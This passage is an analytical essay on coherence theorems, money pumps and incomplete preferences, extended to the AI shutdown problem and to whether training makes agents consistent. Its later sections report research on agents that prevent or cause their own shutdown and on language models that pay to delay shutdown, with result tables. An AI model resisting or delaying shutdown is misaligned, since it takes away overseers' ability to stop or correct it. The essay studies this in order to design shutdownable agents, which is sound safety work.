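Several readers complained that much of the dispute was about what "coherence theorem" means. One compared Thornley's title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, based on an unusually demanding definition of "impossibility theorem". They preferred a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids harming itself in a particular way is consistent in a particular way. Loose use of the term is still common. Levine, for example, calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "the classical coherence theorem" while describing it as a derivation from axioms about preferences.

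Thornley was happy for others to use the term "coherence theorem" as they liked, but argued that any definition loose enough to fit the known theorems is too loose to support the conclusion about AI. That seems correct, whatever the theorems are called.

### From cycles to the other axioms

Gustafsson's arguments are the most careful attempt to establish the exploitability premise without a theorem. The argument for completeness assumes none of the other axioms, the one for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all three. The money pump for completeness, which has to work on agents with preferential gaps, is the most disputed.

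**Transitivity.** Suppose you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. You can taste the difference between one and three, and you prefer three. If you care only about taste, you are indifferent between one and two lumps and between two and three, but you prefer three to one. This violates transitivity without a circle of strict preferences, so the pump with the apple, banana and cherry doesn't work. Gustafsson uses gambles to turn the violation into a circle:

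| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second gamble | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third gamble | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble gives you something better on draw 1 than the second does, and something you like equally well on the other draws. In the same way, the second is better than the third because of draw 3, and the third is better than the first because of draw 2. If you always prefer a gamble that is better on some draw and at least as good on the rest, your strict preferences form a circle, and the exploiter can use it to take your money.

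You might reject that principle, though. If the three draws are equally likely, every gamble gives you the same chances of one, two and three lumps, so you could reasonably not care which gamble you get. Another of Gustafsson's methods assumes that making one of two equally good options slightly worse always breaks the tie, and you might reject that too. Someone could be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves just like a preferential gap, so his argument for completeness applies to it.

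Gustafsson can use either method, without relying on completeness, to rule out circles that combine strict preference and indifference. But the circle in the preferences of Thornley's agent contains a gap. Gustafsson excludes that case by appealing to completeness, and has no separate money pump for it.

**Independence.** In Arbital's version of the Allais paradox, people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with these preferences has a ticket that has a 90% chance of winning $5 million if a coin lands heads and is worthless otherwise, which gives it a 45% chance overall. A trader promises to offer $1 million for the ticket if the coin lands heads.

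The holder knows they would accept, because they prefer the certain million. As long as the trader's promise stands, they effectively have a 50% chance of $1 million. They would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, even after paying a small fee, so they pay the trader to withdraw the promise. They lose the fee however the coin lands, and they could have had the same chance of $5 million for free by refusing to sell.

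This pump needs neither completeness nor transitivity, but it works only on people whose preference reverses when a coin toss comes first. The representation theorem also has to exclude someone who prefers L to M but becomes indifferent when the same coin toss precedes both. Gustafsson replaces L with a slightly worse version that this person still prefers to M. With the coin toss added, the worse version is less attractive than L, which is only as good as M, so the preference reverses and the same pump applies. That step uses transitivity. He uses completeness to exclude people who, once the coin toss is added, neither prefer one option nor are indifferent between them.

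Another money pump targets people who dislike unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If a correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences.

Suppose a coin toss gives such a person a bet on red or yellow if it lands heads, and on black if it lands tails. Their chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever is in the urn. After the toss they would pay two pence to swap the bet on red or yellow for one on black or yellow, or the bet on black for one on red. These swaps would leave their overall chance of winning at one half, so anyone who foresees them will pay a penny before the toss to avoid being offered a swap, though they could have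 refused it for nothing. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, argue that under very general conditions anyone who is drawn to unknown odds, or put off by them, is vulnerable to a money pump.

Suppose someone prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. These preferences violate the continuity axiom. If this person were about to receive two bars with a one in a trillion chance of dying, they would pay a fixed sum, say a penny, to remove the risk. They would pay the same penny if the risk were a thousand times smaller, so an exploiter can get the penny while giving up almost nothing.

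The buyer does become a little safer, so Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument" and admits that the principle behind it may be less plausible than a ban on sure losses. He also gives a reason to think that no ordinary money pump can support continuity. An agent could always choose the lottery with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, and look at the chance of the next worst only to break ties. This agent would satisfy the other three axioms and violate continuity, but nobody could pump it into a sure loss.

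Exploitability, at least as worded in Bales's reconstruction, is therefore false for the continuity axiom. This could matter for AI because a designer might want a system to give absolute priority to avoiding certain outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* supports this kind of design, since non-Archimedean utilities allow some differences in utility to be infinitely larger than others.

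If the argument for completeness fails, Gustafsson's case for the other axioms weakens too. He can still rule out cycles of strict preference and outright reversals like the one in the Allais paradox, but that isn't enough to establish expected utility theory.

### Sticking to a plan

Even the pump against cycles depends on the agent ignoring its earlier plans. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to a plan at moments when it would otherwise have chosen differently. A resolute agent with an apple decides at the start to refuse every offer, and so keeps the apple and all its money. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post about Gustafsson's book, describes someone whose preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms on pizza form a cycle. They know that a trader wants to exploit them, so they refuse to trade, even for a topping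 they prefer at the time.

Gustafsson answers that if the agent still prefers the cherry when the trader offers it, sticking to the plan by refusing means acting against its own preference. He thinks this is irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. The plan may have served the agent's ends when the agent adopted it, but by the last offer the agent can get something it likes better by abandoning the plan.

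The agent might change its preferences when it makes the plan, so that it now prefers the apple to the cherry. It then escapes the pump only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson counts as a success for his argument. Or it might make itself unable to accept later offers, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. But that option wasn't among the trader's offers, and the trader could set up a situation where it is missing or costs more than the pump would take.

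The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson says that these concerns belong in the descriptions of the outcomes, and that it is irrational to have them for their own sake. When the agent holds the banana, its chance to keep the apple for free is already gone. Letting that lost chance affect its choice now would be like finishing a bad meal because it was expensive.

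These replies are fairly persuasive about what a rational agent would do, but much less useful for predicting what an AI system will do. An agent that refuses every offer loses no money, whether or not its reasons are rational. Training that penalises only the loss could produce either an agent without cyclic preferences or one that has them but avoids the loss by keeping to its plans. The reply about changing preferences is the most useful for prediction, because an agent that permanently drops its cyclic preferences has become more consistent. But an agent could also change its preferences only for the duration of a plan and return to cyclic ones afterwards.

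Rabinowicz suggested a milder form of resolution, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to do something else. This protects an agent with a preferential gap, which can keep to its plan without acting against any preference, but not an agent with cyclic preferences, which will want the cherry when the trader offers it. Gustafsson objects that the agent with a gap could also abandon its plan without being irrational. His argument for completeness depends on that objection, because it assumes that an agent can't count on itself to follow through.

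## Competent choice with incomplete preferences

Gustafsson's case for the other axioms relies on completeness (preferring one of any two options or being indifferent between them), so that case depends on whether an agent can violate completeness without losing out.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that has to choose between X and Y, and sometimes takes X and sometimes Y, may be indifferent between them, or its preferences may be incomplete. Elliott Thornley uses small improvements, or "sweetenings", to distinguish the two cases. Someone with no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot we add a dollar to. Any improvement breaks the tie, so they were indifferent. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might stay just as undecided if we add a dollar to the egg. If so, they have a preferential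 gap, which is a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better.

An observer who sees enough choices can detect a gap in preferences. In another of Thornley's examples, a customer sometimes picks pistachio ice cream over mint and sometimes the reverse, and does the same with pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. But between the two kinds of mint, the customer always takes the one with chips. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to give pistachio the same utility as each kind of mint while giving mint with chips more utility than plain mint.

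### Optimal and maximal options

In 1997 Amartya Sen distinguished two ways for an option to be good enough to choose. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and *maximal* if the agent prefers no other option on the menu to it. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, the optimal and maximal options are the same. But if there is a gap between the egg and the album, neither is optimal and both are maximal. An agent that accepts only optimal options couldn't choose between them, while one that accepts any maximal option can take either.

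Imagine a program that buys laptops and scores them for speed and battery life. It prefers one laptop to another only if the first is no worse on either score and better on at least one. Here are three laptops, with the score for speed first:

- A = (5, 2)
- A− = (4, 2)
- B = (2, 5)

The program prefers A to A−, but has gaps between A and B and between A− and B. If only A− and B are on sale, both are maximal. If A is on sale too, B is still maximal but A− isn't. This violates the expansion condition β, so no utility function on the three laptops fits the program's choices. Yet the program never buys a laptop when one it prefers is on sale.

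### The money pump and a way to avoid it

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents like this. The program owns A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The program doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, and the program may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It now has A−, although it could have kept A, which it prefers. This can happen even if the program knows about both offers in advance. If it tosses a fair coin to decide on each offer, it ends up with A− a quarter of the time.

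Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, the laptop buyer can avoid the loss by refusing either swap, without acting against any of its preferences. But those preferences also allow it to accept both swaps and lose out.

Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss. An agent following it never chooses an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. When the program swaps A for B, it turns down A. It prefers A to A−, so it refuses the second swap and keeps B.

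Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X earlier and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could force a choice against the agent's preferences only by ruling out Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leaving only Z, which the agent likes even less. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z. Turning down X could therefore only have led to something worse, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept X. The same reasoning applies to menus with more options.

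The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it can work out what it would do at each later stage and take this into account when choosing earlier. It also takes for granted that the agent remembers what it has turned down and that its preferences don't change.

If an agent cannot foresee its later options, the policy can forbid all of them. Suppose the program swaps A for B, expecting to keep B, but the trader takes B back and offers a choice between A− and a laptop that scores (3, 2). The program turned down A, which it prefers to both, so the policy forbids both. Thornley would blame this loss on the program's ignorance, not its preferences.

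The policy conflicts with Gustafsson's view that past choices shouldn't matter. A program that started with B may swap it for A−, but one that gave up A to get B may not, even though both face the same offer. Thornley replies that an AI designer only needs to know whether the system can make a plan and stick to it, which it can. This is a good reply to the exploitability premise, but it doesn't show that any real system has gaps in its preferences or follows the policy.

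### Several utility functions instead of one

No single utility function can represent the laptop-buying program's preferences, but two functions together can. One scores each laptop on speed and the other scores it on battery life. The program weakly prefers one laptop to another exactly when both functions score the first at least as high as the second.

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general version of this for lotteries. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, but may not be complete. Then there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

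$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega) \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If all the functions rank lotteries the same way, one of them is enough to represent the agent's preferences, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Otherwise, the agent has a preference gap between $L$ and $M$ whenever some functions favour $L$ and others favour $M$.

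The set also determines how much sweetening it takes to close a gap. No improvement in B's battery life would make the laptop buyer prefer it to A, because A is still faster. Now imagine a second buyer who takes weighted averages of the two scores, but is only sure that speed should count for between 40% and 60%. It is enough to check the two extremes:

| Laptop | Average if speed counts for 40% | Average if speed counts for 60% |
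|---|---|---|
| A = (5, 2) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| B = (2, 5) | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| B with battery life 6 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| B with battery life 7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Closing the preferential gap takes two extra points of battery life, because with only one, A still comes out ahead when speed counts for 60%.

Beliefs can be incomplete too. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's axioms, from which an agent's probabilities and utilities can both be derived. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, as when money is worth more in the rain. At least one member of the set must combine ordinary probabilities with a utility function that is the same in every state.

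A set of utility functions is less useful for prediction than a single function. We can use it to predict that the laptop buyer will reject A− when A is on sale, but not whether the buyer will choose A or B. As with any behaviour, we could fit a single function by treating each laptop as a different option after each history of offers, but we would have to know the buyer's choices first.

### Whether the policy completes the preferences

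Thornley's policy might gradually remove the gaps in preference it is meant to protect. After swapping A for B, the program always refuses A−. Someone who started watching at that point might conclude that it prefers B to A−. If each rejected option adds another constraint, an agent with a long history might eventually behave as though its preferences were complete.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) examines this worry, which he calls trammelling, using a generalized version of the policy. The agent excludes any currently acceptable plan that was worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. The proof doesn't require transitivity, only that no cycle of weak preferences includes a strict one, a condition due to Kotaro Suzumura.

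Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it chose that direction arbitrarily, and it could choose the water next time.

When an agent faces a choice it didn't foresee, Thornley's policy can force it to take one option even though it has no preference between the two. Suppose an agent prefers more scoops of ice cream to fewer of the same flavour, but has a gap between any two flavours. It turns down three scoops of mint for two of vanilla, and then unexpectedly has to choose between one scoop of vanilla and two of mint. The policy forbids it to take two scoops of mint because it has already turned down three, so it has to take the vanilla.

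Petersen proves that this effect has limits. If the options fall into groups, such as flavours, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, its choice among the best options from each group always remains arbitrary. However many scoops of mint it has turned down, none was better than the largest serving of mint it could ever be offered. The proof doesn't cover the laptop buyer, whose options don't form such groups, because the buyer can compare a laptop that scores (2, 2) with both A and B but can't compare A with B.

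John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that Petersen had defined trammelling too narrowly. In his view, an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Anyone dealing with the agent cares about what it does, not which other plans it would have been content with. Petersen replied that we can't infer a preference from a single choice. An agent that picks B from a menu of A, A− and B might pick A from the same menu next time, which it wouldn't do if it preferred B.

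The laptop scores show how far each of them is right. Suppose the program treats the scores as utilities and can also choose lotteries. It has no preference between a third laptop, which scores (3, 3), and either A or B. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 3.5 for both speed and battery life, so the program prefers the toss to the third laptop. No weighting of the two scores makes the third laptop the best choice. In general, if a finite set of utility functions describes the agent's preferences and it can randomize among finitely many plans, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of those functions. We can therefore describe a single run as expected utility maximization, as Wentworth suspected. But an observer who worked out the weights from one run could easily mispredict the next, because the agent doesn't have to use the same weights again.

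### Whether an agent has reason to complete its preferences

Even if gaps in an agent's preferences can persist, the agent might do better without them. Wentworth once thought that a market of utility-maximizing traders could avoid exploitation without having a utility function of its own. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that the traders would have reason to make contracts that gave the market a utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains the argument with an example. John and David share a pizza and get a few chances to swap it for one with a different, randomly chosen topping. They swap only if both prefer the new topping.

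| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree to give up these vetoes before the offers begin. If one kind of swap is likely to come up more often than the other, they can keep the agreement fair by making it partly random.

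For example, suppose that in every hundred evenings John and David would turn down ten swaps from mushroom to anchovy and twenty from anchovy to pepperoni. John agrees to accept all of the first kind, and David agrees to accept half of the second. Ignoring any further swaps that this makes possible, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They eat anchovy as often as before, but on ten evenings they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

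The same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. The sweetening test is a test for this pattern. Wentworth and Lorell also show that if the pattern never occurs, a utility function fits the preferences. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit in advance to more complete ones.

The argument has some acknowledged weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they consider each swap, but think ahead when they make the agreement. Also, if their estimates of which offers will come up differ or change, they might not find terms that suit them both.

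The first weakness is the most serious. John and David lose out because they refuse every swap that either of them dislikes. An agent that planned ahead could accept anchovy in the hope of getting pepperoni later, and Petersen's results show that it could do this while keeping the gaps in its preferences. The example therefore gives the agent a reason to choose an undominated plan, but it gives a reason to complete its preferences permanently only if the agent can't plan well enough in each new situation. Permanent completion might still be simpler, since an agent with complete preferences doesn't have to keep track of what it has turned down.

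### Agents that don't care when they shut down

One reader of *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley's 2023 post, challenged him to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley has since tried to design one to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that pursues its goals competently but doesn't resist when people turn it off. He argues that an agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer either running for longer or shutting down sooner, because any slight change to what it can achieve would break a tie, and that it will therefore have a reason to prevent its shutdown or to cause it.

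Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent sees and does until it shuts down. The agent might prefer earning £20 to earning £10 over the same number of steps, but it would have no preference between earning £10 in a short run and £1,000 in a long one. People also lack preferences between some options, but most of these gaps close if one option gets bad enough. Thornley, for instance, has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but would choose pistachio over mint with raisins in it. In the proposed agent, no improvement, however large, would close the gaps.

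Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference about how long it runs won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. In the real world, he says, such an agent can rarely be certain how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries in which the same lengths are all possible. This is his answer to the worry that the agent would resist shutdown at random.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question that shows how this differs from maximizing expected utility. A language model has to draft a mayor's speech, which will get a score out of 10. It can leave its chances of shutdown alone, or it can spend time making a late shutdown more likely and do worse work as a result.

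| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Chance of late shutdown | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time on changing them | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximized its expected score would change the chances of early and late shutdown. Thornley's agent would leave them alone, because doing so results in a better speech whether shutdown comes early or late. Under a stronger condition that Thornley derives, the agent behaves roughly like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down.

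Cullen and colleagues train agents with a reward that discourages them from choosing the same length repeatedly. In a simple grid world, an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times, but can't remember which lengths it chose before. For collecting a coin of value $c$ on run $i$, it receives

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m},$$

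where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two runs were both long. The reward on the third run is multiplied by 0.9 if the run is long and by about 1.11 if it is short. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as many coins as it can in whichever it chooses. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of longer runs, in which there is often more to collect.

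Thornley and colleagues had already trained simple agents to do this in a grid world, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks and tested them on grids not used in training. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always chose the same length on a given grid, and collected about 65% of the coins available for the length they chose. Agents trained with the new reward varied the length and collected about 74%. The researchers suggest the randomness stopped these agents from adapting too closely to the training grids.

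They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 questions that offered a good and a bad result for each of two lengths. They then tested the models on similar questions about new tasks, and on 500 questions like the one about the speech, which were unlike anything in the training. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| Model | Average chance of choosing the longer run | Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | Questions on which paying was the likelier answer |
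|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 99.5% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 48.7% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 78.9% | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 50.2% | 23% | 0% |

The models' average chance of giving something up to delay shutdown fell well below 50%, so they hadn't just learned to answer at random. But the theory requires that chance to be zero. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delaying would have improved its work whether shutdown came early or late, so it had partly learned to avoid delaying whatever the consequences. Qwen usually chose to delay in those cases, as the theory predicts. The models answered multiple-choice questions about shutdown, which is weak evidence about what a capable system would do if someone actually tried to turn it off.

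The agents' usefulness is also open to dispute. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that lengthens the run and collect a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button gets 4, while one that presses it half the time gets 3 on average. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each agent only with the best result for the run length it chose. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can keep doing useful work, and that the loss from choosing shorter runs has no upper limit. If the second coin were worth 100, the agent that presses the button half the time would get 51 on average instead of 100.

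Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but point out that an agent that always chose the longer run would have the kind of preference they are trying to avoid. They expect agents to be more useful outside the grids, where they can't simply choose how long they run and so have no reason to vary it at random. Even there, an agent may give up something its user wants. In the speech example, leaving the chances of shutdown alone lowers the expected score from 6.5 to 6.0, so a user who cares only about the speech would want the agent to change those chances.

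## Whether training for competence makes agents consistent

Cullen and colleagues produced agents with gaps in their preferences by rewarding them for varying how long they ran. Most developers reward a system only for doing its tasks well. According to the avoidance premise, that alone should make a very capable system consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources and training for competence removes waste.

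### How the pressure could work

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways the disadvantages of inconsistency could make agents more consistent. An agent may notice that it is working against itself and revise its preferences. Designers have a reason to favour consistent agents, and selection procedures that keep the most successful systems may favour them too. Consistent agents may also outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace mostly discusses the first way and expects the other two to be similar.

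Grace was answering Shah, who constructs a utility function to fit any behaviour. She accepts the construction but argues that consistency can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent can be inconsistent even if an observer can find a utility function that fits everything it does.

One of her examples is an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evening access, although the basic membership cost $5 and had no such restriction. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants its owner to have a better membership and more money, and just weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its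 own standards. That gives it a reason to change, and gives its makers and owner a reason to change it if they can.

Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

Grace guesses that agents that resolve conflicts among their preferences usually end up close to where they started. An agent that is vague about whether a red ball is worth 10 blue balls or 15 will probably settle on about 12. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to have one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will also waste less, as a company would if it stopped cycling through three chief executives with different plans. Grace concludes that becoming more consistent generally helps an agent pursue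 its goals more effectively, and that this is at least weak evidence of danger.

She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. In hundreds of thousands of years, the pressure hasn't made people consistent, since they still make the Allais choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes only that the pressure isn't zero, and that it arguably makes a system more goal-directed if the system is already at least slightly goal-directed.

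Grace also admits that a truly inconsistent agent may not have reason to reform by its own standards. Suppose an agent values a red ball at exactly 10 blue balls in some comparisons and exactly 15 in others. Together, these values imply that 10 blue balls are worth the same as 15. The agent can repeat the step to show that 15 are worth the same as 22.5, and so on without limit. An agent that reasoned this way could justify becoming less consistent as easily as becoming more consistent. Slightly inconsistent people don't reason this way, and they seem to become more consistent with time. Whether an AI system would do the same depends on how it detects and handles conflicts, which the axioms don't determine.

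### What it means for a real agent to be consistent

Grace's argument relies on an agent having internal preferences that are distinct from its behaviour. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody had explained what these are. Grace suggested that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour, so Ngo thought that Shah's criticism still applied. As for the claim that agents with goals have reason to become expected utility maximizers, Ngo said that he didn't know what it meant for a real agent and doubted that anyone else did, though he didn't call it false.

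Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in video games, who die when their points run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't tell us what a person's health points are. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance to prove that the best way for doctors to decide whom to treat first involved a number like this. Ngo agreed that the number could help with those decisions. But he thought an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would do badly, because the concept doesn't apply to cells, tissues or metabolic pathways.

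The objection is strongest against the idea that agents will reform themselves, since an agent must already have preferences in order to repair them. It is weaker against the other two routes. A developer who sees the $6 gym bill can judge it wasteful by their own standards, without a theory of what the assistant wants. Grace makes a similar point about someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner and the system could have done better between them. But if the pressure comes from the standards of developers and owners, it pushes the system's behaviour towards what they want, and may not make the system's own preferences consistent.

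Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target, which was the inference that an intelligent system must have goals. He thought a superintelligent expert system, which applies a store of specialist knowledge, might not care about anything. Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) and strongly having goals (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). They agreed that the arguments give an agent that weakly has goals some reason to become one that strongly has them, but don't show that an intelligent system must have goals at all.

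Part of the confusion came from the word "imply". Rob Bensinger pointed out in the same discussion that it often means "make likely" in ordinary speech, whereas Shah meant that one thing logically follows from another. Bensinger suggested a different word, and Shah's post is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

### What reinforcement learning removes

The argument resumed in 2026, when Yudkowsky commented on Shah's post that Shah had missed how the original reasoning worked. Yudkowsky's case rests on reinforcement learning, in which training makes actions that earned higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends on later outcomes, a system that pays to trade in a circle will score lower than one that keeps what it has, so training will remove the habit. Yudkowsky argued that training would also "crush out" any overwhelming preference for histories that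 contain circular trades. He thinks natural selection had the same effect on animals, which mostly behave in daily life as if they ranked what they want. He cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as a sign that this happens in practice.

One respondent answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, and the second is that a highly competent agent of this kind will do dangerous things such as gather resources. Shah had only said that the second part doesn't work without the first. The respondent agreed that training can make outcomes matter to an agent, because developers already reward language models for reaching results that a program can check. But this is a claim about what developers do, and no theorem about preferences establishes it.

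To show that the missing part matters, the respondent imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. The students want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers, and none of them wants to end the lesson with a lot of pretend money, so they pass up easy profits. Another commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that whoever followed more consistent procedures would then control the trading.

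This reply is right about markets, where even someone who makes a profit by accident gains more influence over prices. But the market enforces consistency only about money. A student who ended up with most of the money could still have circular preferences among other things, and spend it trading one for another until they were back where they started.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Suppose a delivery robot gets 100 points for each parcel and loses 1 for every minute it takes. Driving round a three-minute loop would lose it 3 points, so training should remove the loop. If two routes take equally long, a robot that always picks the one on the left scores the same as any other, so the reward doesn't favour changing that habit. If the robot drives in circles only when it snows, and it never snows during training, that habit can survive too. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong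 for inconsistencies that lower the reward in situations like those in training, and weak for the rest. The argument also depends on what the developer rewards. If the robot lost points for every rude remark to a customer, training would give it a preference about what happens along the way as well as about the delivery.

Longer tasks put more pressure on a system to be consistent. Some writers on AI safety argue that tasks require consistency from any kind of mind that carries them out. A system that spends months building a business has to make thousands of actions serve the same plan, and one that changes its aims every five minutes will fail. Developers want systems that can finish long tasks, so they have a reason to train for consistency. However, a task only requires consistency while it lasts. A model could work all day for one company and then, in a separate run, work just as steadily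 for its main competitor. No single ranking of which company does better would fit both runs. A utility function that rewards following instructions would fit them, but it depends on the history of each run as well as the outcome.

### Caring about more than outcomes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that very capable AI will almost certainly have some preferences about how the world ends up, but could also have preferences about how it gets there. A sincere desire to be a good friend is a preference of the second kind. Byrnes considered three reasons to expect that only preferences about outcomes would remain.

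One argument is that systems that care only about outcomes would outcompete the others. Byrnes replied that a system needs only to be effective enough to stop rivals from appearing. He is confident that a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could do this, even though von Neumann, like everyone, cared about more than outcomes. This reply assumes that one system gets far ahead of all the others. If many systems of similar strength competed for a long time, small advantages would matter more.

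Another argument is that a system that reflected on its preferences would drop the ones that weren't about outcomes. Byrnes thinks people find this plausible because they picture such preferences as rules that the system obeys grudgingly while looking for loopholes. But a person who wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be a better one, not to look for ways out of it.

He takes more seriously the possibility that training itself favours a single-minded pursuit of reward by any means. He expects AI that learns much as a brain does, and he thinks the danger is real for such a system if its reward depends only on its outward behaviour. He believes human brains avoid this problem and hopes researchers can find other kinds of reward that also avoid it, but nobody has worked out what these would be.

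One commenter argued that a system that wants more people to be alive will want any successor it builds to share that preference, but a system that only objects to committing murder itself has no such reason to build successors that object to it. The commenter compared the second system to someone who is disgusted by picking up insects but happy to have somebody else do it. Another commenter replied that integrity isn't like disgust. If an employer asked an honest person to build a trustworthy successor, and to speak up if they wouldn't really try, that person would try to pass on their honesty. Byrnes suggested that a system could also want the world to keep some property continuously, such as a particular person staying in control. The system would have reason to give its successors this preference, even though it isn't only about the distant future.

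A system that gives up profit to avoid lying can satisfy all four axioms. Suppose its utility is its profit in pounds, minus 500 for each lie it tells. It would prefer making £600 honestly to making £900 with one lie, which has a utility of only 400. An observer who recorded only profits would think it had wasted £300. If training rewarded only profits, and lying raised them, training would tend to reduce the penalty the system places on lying. That would change the system's preferences without making them more consistent.

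### The costs of consistency

Bales agrees that training probably makes systems less exploitable. He doubts that it makes them unexploitable, because full consistency has drawbacks and its benefits are smaller than they seem.

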